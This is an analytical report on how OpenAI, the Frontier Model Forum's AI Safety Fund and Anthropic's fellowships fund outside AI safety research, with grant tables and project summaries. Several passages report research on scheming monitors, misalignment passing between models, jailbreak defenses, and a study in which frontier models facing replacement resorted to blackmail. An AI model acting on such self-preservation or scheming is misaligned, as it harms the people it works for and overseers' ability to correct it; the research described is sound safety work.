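OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million (£5.6 million) in February 2026, two months before it announced the fellowship. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund opened in July 2025 with more than £15 million from backers that included Anthropic, and a second group that included OpenAI later added £12 million. OpenAI's contribution was nearly half of the added money and about a fifth of the £27 million total.

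AISI announced the new backers and the first 60 awards together. OpenAI said its gift would pay for more of the projects the fund had already vetted. It therefore had no say over individual projects, but it knew what kind of work it was supporting. OpenAI named complexity theory, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography among the fund's subjects, but named none of them for the fellowship.

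OpenAI justified the gift partly by saying that today's dominant alignment methods may stop working as models improve, and that it wants research that would still matter if they did. It called for "uncorrelated" work, whose success doesn't depend on the same assumptions as OpenAI's own. This is a decent argument for letting someone else choose the projects, since OpenAI's researchers would probably favor proposals that resembled their own ideas. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told DIGIT that the gift "complements our internal alignment work".

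OpenAI's own share of the $10 million Fast Grants may have been $5 million or less, which would make the gift larger. The gift probably also costs more than the fellowship, for which OpenAI has published no budget. Astra, the Constellation program in which OpenAI's mentors took part, pays fellows $8,400 a month and budgets about $15,000 a month per fellow for computing. At those rates, a five-month fellowship costs about $117,000 per fellow, and OpenAI would need 64 fellows to match the gift. These are small sums for OpenAI, which, as DIGIT pointed out, was then close to a deal that would value it at $850 billion.

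### Calls on single subjects

OpenAI has also funded outside work on four narrower subjects.

| Subject | Date | Sum | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 2023, with wider topics from March 2025 | $1 million at first | 28 projects from more than 1,000 applications by March 2025 |
| Mental health | December 2025 | Up to $2 million | More than 1,000 applications |
| Economic and social policy | Awards in August 2026 | $1 million, plus up to $1 million in API credits | 14 projects from more than 400 responses |
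| Children's safety | November 2026 | $2 million | Gift to a research network |

The cybersecurity program began in the same year as the Fast Grants. OpenAI offered cash or API credits in increments of $10,000, strongly preferred practical tools for defenders, and refused to fund research on attacks. *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* lists David Wagner's lab at the University of California, Berkeley, among the winners. In March 2025, OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* set five new priorities: patching software, keeping models from leaking private training data, detecting intruders, connecting AI to security tools, and making agents harder to attack.

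Two of those priorities are related to the fellowship's later interest in privacy and agents, although the problems differ. For example, a company that secures an agent against hackers may still have trouble supervising it.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program application* says that applicants should plan to share their results as widely as possible and must accept that the company may develop or fund an identical idea without them. On the form, OpenAI asks for data on where current models fall short in security work, which would be useful to the company whether or not it funded the applicant.

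The mental health call came from OpenAI's safety systems organization and was open for less than three weeks. In *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025), OpenAI offered between $5,000 and $100,000 per project and suggested nine topics. Most concern how a chatbot should behave, for instance when talking to teenagers or grieving people, and whether its safeguards work when someone describes distress in slang or in a language with little training data. OpenAI asked for datasets, tests, scoring guides or practical findings that could inform its own safety work. Applicants needed a research affiliation, significant experience with mental health, or both. A panel that included OpenAI's researchers chose the winners, and the company's January 2026 update doesn't name them.

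OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) does name its winners. Nine of the 14 projects are about broadening economic opportunity, on subjects like taxation, employment benefits and electricity supply. The other five are about resilience, and three of those are close to AI safety:

- The Institute for Security and Technology will define warning signs that an AI system is improving itself out of control, and work out when companies should alert governments.
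- The Nuclear Threat Initiative will design a way for countries to share information about biological risks from AI.
- The Council on Strategic Risks will train national-security professionals in the safety of advanced AI.

Among the topics of OpenAI's own recent grants, uncontrolled AI self-improvement is about as close as any to the concerns that motivated the Fast Grants. It appeared in a call for policy proposals.

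OpenAI's gift for children's safety funds tools to measure how AI affects children. *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* links the gift to the company's support for legislation on the subject. OpenAI published the piece under Global Affairs, where it also published the policy grants.

All four sums are tiny next to the $1 billion OpenAI committed in September 2026 to getting people to use its models for defense. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, the money will go to subsidized cybersecurity products, training and support, not research grants.

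### The Foundation's grants

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, pledged in 2026 to give away $1 billion within a year, according to WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*. The Foundation's grants are separate from the company's. For example, OpenAI told applicants for its mental health grants that the company, not the Foundation, would pay for them.

The Foundation funds safety work through a program called AI Resilience. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba says the Foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants across four areas: biological threats, cybersecurity, AI's effects on young people, and the safety of AI models. For model safety, he wants independent institutions to evaluate models, public infrastructure to check how companies deploy them, and progress in alignment science.

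Zaremba gives no breakdown by area. Even a tenth of $130 million would exceed the Fast Grants budget, so model safety could easily receive more from the Foundation than it ever has from the company. But there seems to be no public list of recipients. Around the start of October 2026, the OpenAI Foundation still listed Zaremba's essay as the latest news on the program. In September it added Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, to its board.

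Zaremba also openly acknowledges a change of view. He writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended primarily on solving technical alignment, but that "we now believe it is only one part of the puzzle". He still calls alignment critical.

Most of the Foundation's other grants have nothing to do with safety research. Its People-First AI Fund has committed $50 million a year to American community groups. The first year's grants included $40.5 million for 208 organizations (OpenAI Foundation, *Update on the People-First AI Fund*). *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists 163 more, including a Nashville jazz workshop that wants to make its concert archive searchable. The 2026 rules exclude university research centers and think tanks (OpenAI Foundation, *Committing to communities*, 2026). The Foundation does fund medical research, with more than $125 million for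 health datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026).

OpenAI's nonprofit may have paid for some superalignment research well after the superalignment team ended. A grants database entry, Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, lists superalignment awards of $950,000 each from the nonprofit to Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon University in 2025. The entry is unconfirmed, and the payments could be late installments of Fast Grants from 2024.

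### How much has changed

Comparing only the 2023 and 2026 lists exaggerates the change. OpenAI was already funding cybersecurity in 2023 through a different program, so misuse wasn't really a new interest in 2026. Interpretability and scalable oversight have moved to MATS, and the Alignment Project covers abstract theory. Of the major topics from 2023, only weak-to-strong generalization has no obvious place in the later programs.

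OpenAI's account of the division of labor between its staff and outside researchers explains the gift well but the fellowship less well. The company published it before the fellowship call, so the account wasn't an excuse made up afterward. OpenAI had recommended leaving conceptual and exploratory ideas to outsiders, yet the fellowship favors empirical research on subjects like agents and safety evaluation, and asks outsiders to do it without internal access. Outsiders can do some of this work with API credits, and a privacy expert may know things that OpenAI's staff don't. Still, if OpenAI had designed the fellowship around its own argument, the list of subjects would probably look more like the Alignment Project's.

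OpenAI's staff seem to have changed what research they select and supervise. In 2023 they picked proposals about superhuman AI themselves. Now they mostly pick and mentor work on systems that exist or soon will, and they have left much of the more speculative research to a British government institute. That fits Kahn's reading of the 2024 reorganization as a move toward testing models under development. The change doesn't show that OpenAI spends less on long-term alignment, and the $7.5 million gift suggests that it may spend more.

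The fellows are due to finish by February 5, 2027, and their work will be better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than any of the lists. If several of them studied interpretability or the supervision of superhuman models, then the one-sentence list in the April announcement was not a full account of what OpenAI wanted studied.

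## What do competing companies fund together through the AI Safety Fund?

OpenAI chose its fellowship's topics alone, but it paid for the AI Safety Fund's research jointly with three of its main competitors.

The fund is a project of the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded and that Amazon and Meta later joined. The Forum identifies good safety practices, supports research and helps its members share information about threats. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes the Forum's main concern as significant risks to public safety and security, including those from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. Most of what companies call alignment does not fit that description or fits it only marginally.

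### Who pays and who decides

The Forum launched the fund on October 25, 2023. The Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) lists eight initial donors: the Forum's four founding companies, the Packard and Patrick J. McGovern foundations, Eric Schmidt, and Skype cofounder Jaan Tallinn, who gives heavily to AI safety. Later lists replace Schmidt with his organization, Schmidt Sciences. Amazon and Meta have seats on the Forum's board but aren't listed as donors to the fund.

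No donor's share seems to be public. The Forum first put the fund's size at more than $10 million and later at $12 million. If the eight donors had given equally, each would have paid $1.5 million. OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project was five times that amount and more than half the size of the fund.

The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit with no AI products, ran the fund at first. It promised an advisory board with a range of perspectives. In later calls for proposals, it told applicants that the fund was independent of its donors and that criticizing donors wouldn't rule out a grant.

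When Meridian announced its closure in June 2025, applicants to the second round had been waiting about five months for an answer. The Frontier Model Forum took over and made the awards that November. It isn't clear how much of the selection Meridian had finished before the handover. According to an unofficial copy of the AI Safety Fund's old homepage, the reasons for the move were the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and its ability to match grants to emerging priorities. That connection is also an obvious reason to worry about the fund's independence. The Forum used to describe the fund as "administered independently", but on its current page it says only that it manages the fund directly.

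The Forum's board has one member from each of its six companies. At least four of them work in policy or public affairs, including OpenAI's head of national security policy and Anthropic's head of global affairs. There is no evidence that the board picks grants, but its members probably spend more of their time on what governments expect of their companies than the researchers who wrote OpenAI's Fast Grants call do.

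### The first round

In April 2024, the fund gave its first grants to researchers it had approached itself, without an open competition, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The grants were for developing new ways to evaluate what frontier models can do and what risks they pose, through benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

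The Forum later reported that 12 recipients had shared $4 million, an average of about $333,000. They worked on biological safety tests, dangerous capabilities and detecting deceptive behavior by AI. Meridian had planned to announce the recipients in July 2024, but the Forum's publications name only two: SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Nemesys Insights, a consultancy. We can't learn much from the other ten grants without knowing who received them or for what projects.

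Both named recipients worked on biology, but the Forum chose them to showcase in its annual report, so their work may not be representative of the whole round.

### The calls of late 2024

Meridian opened the second round to everyone, with three requests for proposals (RFPs). The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity and the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity appeared together in November. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on AI agents followed a month later and also covered synthetic media, meaning AI-generated images, audio, video and text.

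| Call | Open | Award size | What a project had to focus on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | November 18, 2024 to January 20, 2025 | $350,000–$600,000 | Frontier models, their applications, or relevant tools |
| Cybersecurity | November 18, 2024 to January 20, 2025 | $350,000–$600,000 | Frontier models and their deployed versions |
| AI agents and synthetic media | December 16, 2024 to January 31, 2025 | Up to $500,000 | Frontier models and their deployed versions |

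Academic labs, nonprofits, independent researchers and "mission-driven" companies could apply. Projects could last up to a year, half the maximum for OpenAI's Fast Grants. Reviewers considered each applicant's track record in safety, but people without one could still win funding if their project was promising and well defined.

The cybersecurity call was almost entirely about measurement, and none of its suggested topics was a new defense. Meridian wanted tests of whether models can find new security holes, write code to exploit them and automate long attacks. It also wanted uplift studies that compare help from AI with help from sources such as internet access or an expert coach. It suggested tests of AI-written phishing and forecasts of how AI would change the cost and number of attacks.

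Four of the six biosecurity topics were also about measurement, such as whether a model could help someone conceal work on a weapon. The other two were about safeguards. One was unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model so that no prompt can bring it back. The other was making downloadable models resistant to tampering, so that users can't easily train the safeguards away.

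The fund cared more about building safeguards than its biology and cybersecurity calls alone suggest. In its agent call, it asked for systems to prove an agent's identity, records of who had modified an agent, tests for unexpected behavior, and scalable oversight, one of the main topics of the Fast Grants. For synthetic media, it asked for tests of watermarks and other marks of origin.

### Deployed models only

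In April 2024, the fund said it would award funding only to projects "researching deployed versions" of state-of-the-art, general-purpose AI models.

The later calls link to the Forum's definition of a frontier model, which is a general-purpose model that outperforms every model widely deployed for at least 12 months. The comparison may use ordinary benchmarks or tests of dangerous capabilities. The standard rises as models improve, so a model that qualifies today will eventually stop qualifying. A downloadable model a few months behind the leaders can still qualify if it outperforms everything that has been in wide use for a year.

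Under the 2024 rule, a biologist could test whether a chatbot on the market gives good advice about a failed virus experiment, and a security researcher could look for jailbreaks in it. Several other kinds of work were out:

- testing a model before its release, when the company could still delay it
- comparing versions saved during training to see when a model begins to deceive
- training small models from scratch to study a problem in a simple form
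- pure theory, such as Li and Arora's project for the Fast Grants

There were good practical reasons for the rule. Outsiders can't study an unreleased model without its developer's permission, and other researchers can more easily check results on a model anyone can use. The rule also suited the donors, since none of them had to open an unreleased model to a study their competitors were helping to fund. The public documents don't show which of these reasons led to the rule.

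The fund relaxed the rule in its open calls, though unevenly. For cybersecurity and agents, it dropped the word "only" but still asked for a focus on "frontier AI models and their deployed versions". Biosecurity applicants could instead study applications and biodesign tools (specialized programs for designing things like proteins). The suggested topics also stretched the original rule. For example, removing dangerous knowledge from a model creates a new version that nobody has deployed. In all three calls, the fund still required proposals to apply directly to frontier AI, so a theorem about learning in general would have had trouble qualifying.

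### The eleven projects

The Frontier Model Forum announced the second round's winners on December 11, 2025. They shared over $5.2 million, or about $473,000 each. The Forum published titles without summaries, so the sorting below relies partly on judgment.

| Topic | Recipient | Project | Apparent aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | California Institute of Technology | AI detection of biological threats that mimic proteins | Safeguard |
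| Biosecurity | Faculty AI | Automated red-teaming for biological risks | Measurement |
| Biosecurity | FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI-driven design of experiments | Measurement |
| Biosecurity | SecureBio | Tests of agents on tasks that could enable large-scale harm | Measurement |
| Cybersecurity | Morgan State University | Human performance with and without AI tools | Measurement |
| Cybersecurity | Nemesys Insights | Benchmark and uplift study on "ICS", presumably industrial control systems | Measurement |
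| Cybersecurity | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cybersecurity risks of agents that operate computers | Measurement |
| AI agents | Apollo Research | Monitors that detect scheming by agents | Safeguard |
| AI agents | Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of agents | Safeguard |
| AI agents | University of Toronto | The role of sanctions in groups of AI models | Study of behavior |
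| Misuse or robustness | FAR.AI | The "safety-adversary gap" in language models | Measurement |

Seven projects concern biology or cybersecurity. Seven, including some of the same ones, mainly measure a danger or weakness. SecureBio's project could equally count as a project on agents, which would make the topics more evenly balanced.

Apollo's project is the closest to the concerns of OpenAI's former Superalignment team. It develops monitors to detect scheming, which is when an AI pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. The monitors are "black box", meaning that they use an agent's visible behavior and not its internals, so a company could use them on any agent, including a competitor's.

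The Forum lists synthetic content among the risks the grants address, but no title clearly mentions it. The selectors may have received weak proposals on the subject or decided it mattered less. SecureBio and Nemesys, both winners in the first round, won again.

### What the tests found

SecureBio used its first grant to build the Virology Capabilities Test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes 322 questions, many with original photographs, about practical problems in virus research. Troubleshooting is a demanding test because experienced scientists often learn it in the lab instead of from textbooks. Developers still use the test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a new model's results on the test's text-only questions, though it lists 279 questions in the full benchmark rather than 322.

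Nemesys wrote roughly 1,000 prompts covering the steps from acquiring a dangerous bacterium to using it. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), a later proposal for testing AI agents in biology, calls the Nemesys framework an important step toward realistic scenarios, but objects that it assesses separate tasks and has no explicit scale for how far a user has escalated toward harm.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) uses three tasks to test whether AI agents can do practical biology work, which a question-and-answer test can't measure. The agents had to design DNA fragments that join into a longer sequence, disguise fragments so that DNA sellers' safety checks would miss them, and write code for a laboratory robot. Biologists with programming experience attempted the same tasks, with up to five hours for each.

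| Task | Mean expert score | Range of model scores |
|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments | 33% | 70–100% |
| Evading safety checks | 22% | 39–78%, from the four models that mostly cooperated |
| Programming a laboratory robot | 20% | 51–100% |

These numbers probably exaggerate the models' advantage. Liu and colleagues set every task as a coding problem, while a biologist would normally design DNA fragments with a dedicated program. They also saw experts lose points because of coding errors. But in a real laboratory, scripts from an OpenAI model assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts, after the model fixed errors that a human assistant reported.

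Three of the eight models refused the evasion task every time. This result is useful to companies because it shows both whether a safeguard works and what a model can do.

ABC-Bench closely matches the title of SecureBio's second project for the fund, but it may not be the work the grant paid for. Companies were using its tasks by mid-2025, before the Forum made the awards, and the paper lists Sentinel Bio, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and unnamed others as funders. It is better to treat it as an example of the kind of test SecureBio builds.

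#### A trial with people

The Forum and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, also paid for a larger study, outside the fund's two rounds, of whether AI helps beginners succeed in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One had only the internet, while the other also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in.

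Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference well within chance. AI users did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though that difference fell just short of statistical significance, and they tended to get further through the steps of each task. Pooling the data, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

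So few people finished the trial that it could easily have missed a real effect. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models are also long out of date, so the result is weak reassurance about current ones.

The trial is a problem for the tests the fund paid for. Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their high scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, but the models gave beginners little measurable help. A high score may show that a model could help an expert who knows what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. If so, the test measures a real ability but is a poor guide to how many more people could make a weapon with a model's help.

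The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the board that authorized publication. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance, and they say the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. But the result was fairly comfortable for the companies, so its publication doesn't show what the Forum would have done with a frightening one.

### Common ground or safety policies?

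One possible reason competitors spend their joint money mostly on misuse and measurement is that they can agree on these areas. No company wants its chatbot to help a terrorist, and a virology test doesn't require companies to reveal how they train their models. Better alignment methods are more awkward to share because they can also improve products. Training on human feedback, for instance, helped make ChatGPT useful.

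The Frontier Model Forum's more recent work fits this explanation. In late 2026, its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* offered a common way to score jailbreaks by the capabilities they unlock and how easy the jailbreaks are to find and use. Representatives of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI praised it. The companies agreed on how to rate an attack, which is much easier than agreeing on how to build a model that resists it.

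But competitors can also agree to fund alignment. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all support the Alignment Project, and Granted AI, a website about grants, called the project's expansion a sign of "rare consensus" among developers, governments and academic funders. This weakens the explanation but doesn't refute it, because the UK government's institute had already chosen the project's direction. The companies only had to approve of that direction, which required less agreement than writing a research agenda together would have.

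The other explanation is that the companies needed the tests. Many of them have adopted safety policies that require them to add safeguards or hold a model back if it reaches a certain dangerous capability. Open Philanthropy, an independent funder, points out that such commitments rely on accurate evaluations. A company that promises to act when its model can seriously help a bioterrorist, for example, needs a way to test for that ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* is looking for common evaluations and risk thresholds, which are close to what the fund bought from SecureBio and Nemesys.

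There is direct evidence that companies use the grantees' work this way. Anthropic and OpenAI have reported results on ABC-Bench's tasks when releasing models. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), Nemesys put 120 biology questions to an Amazon model and had three experts score each answer. The model directly answered 78, including 44 that experts had said it definitely should not answer. Nemesys concluded that the model had an ability necessary, but not sufficient, to cross the biological weapons threshold in Amazon's safety policy. As far as anyone has disclosed, the fund didn't pay for that assessment, but it had supported Nemesys's work on the same subject.

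Both explanations predict grants for biology and cybersecurity, so those grants don't favor either one. Synthetic media is a better test. Companies could easily cooperate on watermarks, and the fund invited proposals about them, but watermarks don't help a company determine whether its model has crossed a threshold for weapons or cyberattacks. The apparent lack of any grant on synthetic media therefore slightly favors the safety-policy explanation. The Toronto project on sanctions counts slightly against it, because a study of how groups of AI models regulate each other is hard to connect to any such threshold.

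The need for tests seems to better explain which subjects the fund chose, while common ground helps explain why the companies paid for them jointly. If every company uses the same outside test, nobody can accuse one of them of writing an easy test for itself. Each company also gets the test for a fraction of its cost. But others want such tests too. Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organization, has paid FAR.AI and another group to develop evaluations of AI manipulation for European regulators. The fund's interest in measurement is therefore weaker evidence of commercial motives than it might seem.

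### The remaining money

The two rounds total about $9.2 million. If the fund's total is $12 million, at most $2.8 million is left, before administrative costs. The Forum's annual letter gives a higher figure of more than $10 million allocated, perhaps because it includes other grants such as the laboratory trial.

The Frontier Model Forum plans to spend the remaining $2.8 million on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks" in AI safety and security, but it hasn't named the bottlenecks. At the second round's average, the money would pay for five more projects. As of August 2026 the Forum listed only two rounds, and there was no public sign of another open call or new donations. The plan sounds more like the first round than the second, with the Forum choosing the research questions and then finding people to answer them. If so, the last grants will be better evidence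 of the companies' shared priorities than the earlier ones, provided the Forum publishes who received them and why.

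## What do Anthropic's fellowships show about its research agenda?

In July 2024, four months before the AI Safety Fund opened its first public calls, Anthropic sought similar tests on its own. *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations* offered funding to outside organizations that could measure what advanced models can do, and linked the offer directly to the company's safety policy.

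That policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023 and has since reached version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026). At the time of the call, it defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set the safeguards and security required for models with certain capabilities. Tests for these levels came first on Anthropic's list. They covered cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, manipulation, other threats to national security, misalignment, and models acting autonomously, for example by doing AI research or copying themselves out of the company's computers.

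The call supports the safety-policy explanation of the AI Safety Fund's grants better than anything the fund has published, because at least one donor said it wanted such tests to carry out its own safety policy.

But Anthropic also wanted tests that went beyond its safety levels, including tens of thousands of new science questions and tasks hard enough to challenge graduate students, and tests in more of the world's languages. A company can use such tests to look for danger or to measure how good its product is. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches new program to fund creation of more reliable AI benchmarks* (2024) presented the call as an attempt to prove that Anthropic's models beat everyone else's. The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding for AI model risk and capability evaluation tools* pointed out that Anthropic hadn't made clear how it would share the results with the rest of the industry.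 Anthropic also didn't say how much funding it would provide.

Anthropic has since gone further and now gives some outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, would get access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its own conclusions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, one of the AI Safety Fund's grantees.

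Anthropic's fellowships are better evidence of what its researchers are curious about than evaluations are, because the researchers have to think of new projects for every cohort, while an evaluation is designed to answer a question the company has already chosen.

### The fellowship's terms

Anthropic announced the Fellows Program in 2024 as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. Over the previous year, Anthropic had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators. It aimed the pilot mainly at mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into AI safety, and hoped each fellow would finish as first or joint first author of a paper. It now runs several four-month cohorts a year, and more than 200 people have taken part.

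Anthropic pays fellows $3,850 a week in the United States, £2,310 in Britain or 4,300 Canadian dollars in Canada. The stipend is about twice what Constellation pays its Astra fellows. Over four months, the American stipend comes to about $67,000, and the $60,000 computing budget brings the total to roughly $127,000 per fellow. The earliest cohorts may have had different terms, but if all 200 fellows had cost that much, Anthropic would have spent about $25 million, two and a half times the budget of OpenAI's Fast Grants.

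Applicants don't need a PhD, published papers or experience in machine learning, but they must be fluent in the programming language Python. They also need authorization to work in the US, the UK or Canada, and must stay in that country during the program. Anthropic sponsors visas for regular staff but not for fellows.

The visa rule probably excludes more people than any other, but it's weak evidence about research priorities, since four months is a short time to justify a visa application. The Python rule is more informative because Anthropic wants empirical projects, which in practice means running experiments on models. A mathematician who works with pen and paper could have won one of OpenAI's Fast Grants but would have trouble getting into this program.

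### How fellows get their projects

The selection process has five steps:

1. Candidates apply through Constellation, the Berkeley center that also works with OpenAI's fellows. They face a reference check, technical assessments, interviews and a discussion of research.
2. Anthropic researchers who act as mentors pitch project ideas to the people who get in.
3. Each fellow chooses an idea and pairs up with a mentor.
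4. The two of them shape the project together.
5. The fellow works on it full-time and aims to produce something public, usually a paper.

Anthropic's fellowship projects start as ideas that its own researchers want someone to pursue, within the company's stated priorities. A finished project is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic's researchers cared about the question. The absence of a topic is weaker evidence that they didn't care, because outsiders don't see the ideas that no fellow took up. OpenAI instead chose among proposals that researchers wrote for its Fast Grants, so a topic with many winners might have been popular with OpenAI or only with applicants.

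In December 2026, Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* sorted projects from four other programs by theme and argued that a fellowship project is "more like a bet than a menu". That seems true of Anthropic's program too, since a mentor who pitches a project may have to spend four months on it.

### The safety topics

The topics Anthropic offers its safety fellows have hardly changed.

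| Area | Pilot, announced 2024 | Cohorts of May and July 2026 | Cohort of January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial robustness and AI control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model organisms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interpretability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI welfare | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Yes | Not by name | Not by name |
| AI security | No | In a partner program | Yes |

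A model organism is a model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehavior under controlled conditions. AI welfare research asks whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally.

OpenAI kept only three of its seven topics between 2023 and 2026. Anthropic has kept all but one of its own, and its security fellows still do some work on the topic it no longer lists. In one project, they built AI agents that found $4.6 million worth of vulnerabilities in smart contracts, which are programs that move money on a blockchain. Anthropic concluded that AI now has the dangerous capability to exploit such vulnerabilities on its own at a profit.

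Model organisms are the clearest difference from OpenAI's Fast Grants, which left them out. Anthropic offered the subject to outsiders from the start.

Anthropic's agenda is also linked to OpenAI's old one through its researchers. Anthropic's list of possible mentors for the 2026 cohorts includes Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, and Collin Burns, who was first author on that team's weak-to-strong paper.

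### Three projects

#### Subliminal learning

Fellows Alex Cloud and Minh Le worked with colleagues and with mentors including Samuel Marks and Owain Evans to study how one model's traits can pass to another. They took a "teacher" model with a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on those sequences. The student came to prefer owls too, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls.

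Misalignment spread in the same way, and rigorous filtering of the data didn't prevent it. But the effect appeared only when teacher and student had the same base model, meaning both started from the same initial training. This suggests that the numbers probably carry statistical traces of the teacher that affect only a closely related model, rather than a coded message that any model could learn.

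The result matters to any company that trains new models on text from its older ones. If an older model has a hidden fault, the new model may pick it up even if the company removes everything suspicious from the text. Using text from a model with a different base model should help, though a company that wants to build on its own best model may not like that option. The finding isn't specific to Claude, so Anthropic's competitors can use it as easily as Anthropic can.

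#### Open-source circuit tracing

Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski worked on attribution graphs, which partially map a model's internal steps, and released their tools for anyone to use. Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey mentored them.

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answers "Austin". It may have worked out "Texas" on the way, or it may have learned to associate Dallas with Austin directly. A researcher can draw the graph for this answer and look for a feature, a pattern of internal activity, that corresponds to Texas, then change that feature's strength and run the model again. If the answer changes, Texas was probably a step in the calculation.

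This last test is important because the graphs are incomplete, and a plausible graph might leave out whatever produced the answer. The project mainly produced a method rather than a discovery about a particular model. The method benefits researchers elsewhere and gives them a reason to do interpretability research the way Anthropic does.

#### Rapid response to jailbreaks

Anthropic incorporated the third project directly into its own defenses. Developers usually protect a model before release and then leave the defense unchanged, so a new jailbreak can keep working for some time. An Anthropic fellow developed techniques that can block an entire new class of attacks given only a handful of examples.

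Anthropic calls this work a key component of its ASL-3 deployment safeguards, the protections its scaling policy required for releasing models at that level. The fellow's research thus helped Anthropic meet a condition it had set for selling its product. Of the three projects, this one is the hardest to separate from the company's commercial needs, though that doesn't make it less useful for safety.

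Fellows have also produced less flattering results. In another project, they placed 16 frontier models in simulated companies, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. When faced with replacement or a conflict with their goals, some models from several developers resorted to harmful behavior, including blackmail. Anthropic advertises this study on the program's page, which it would not do if it wanted only good publicity.

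### Advice for everyone else

Anthropic has also published a long list of research directions for people it doesn't fund. It asked members of its Alignment Science team to describe open problems they thought were important, then sorted the answers into categories. It called the list a "tasting menu" and warned that these weren't necessarily problems it was working on or would support. It wanted progress on many of them but lacked the capacity to pursue them itself.

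The recommendations seem to be an extension of Anthropic's agenda, although they sound like a list of leftovers. If they were leftovers, fellows would mostly be working on other things, since Anthropic says they study its own priorities. But their work overlaps a lot with the list. The list includes the study of what happens inside models, which is what circuit tracing is for, and it mentions "rapid response" to new jailbreaks by name. Other published work by fellows also clearly fits the list, such as Petri, a tool for auditing models, and persona vectors, which concern a model's personality.

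Only subliminal learning has no close match on the list. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that mentors and fellows can pursue a surprising idea that nobody had thought to recommend.

The projects Anthropic advertises don't include some recommended subjects, such as detecting when a model's internal activity looks unusual, or preventing large groups of AI agents from ignoring a problem because each assumes another will deal with it. But the advertised projects are a small sample. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also includes work on confining dangerous knowledge to one part of a model so that developers can remove it easily. This is similar to unlearning, another recommended subject.

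The list also closely resembles OpenAI's 2023 call. It includes all seven Fast Grants topics, including weak-to-strong generalization, which OpenAI's later programs seem to have dropped.

One proposal addresses a weakness in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment, whose large models were bad at imitating their supervisors. Anthropic's researchers suggest building an experiment in which the student does understand its supervisor's mistakes. If *R\** is a correct way of scoring answers, a researcher would:

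1. add systematic errors to *R\** to make a flawed score, *R*
2. make sure the student model understands the errors, for example by describing them in its instructions
3. train the student to score well on *R*, perhaps with the help of some oversight method
4. check how well its answers score on *R\**

For example, *R* might give full marks to any wrong answer that comes with a confident explanation. A student that exploits this will score well on *R* and badly on *R\**. An oversight method works if it keeps the student's *R\** score high despite the student being able to exploit *R*. A university lab could probably run this experiment on a small model, so it suits outside researchers.

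On its blog, Anthropic recommends leaving tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons capabilities mostly to others. It wants these tests to take place in secured labs, in coordination with governments. In 2024, it had offered to fund outside organizations to develop such tests. The two positions are compatible because a company can vet an organization it funds but not every reader of its blog.

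### Papers and job offers

Anthropic has changed the success figures it advertises several times.

| When | Publication | Jobs at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Around December 2025 | Over 80% of the first cohort produced papers | Over 40% joined |
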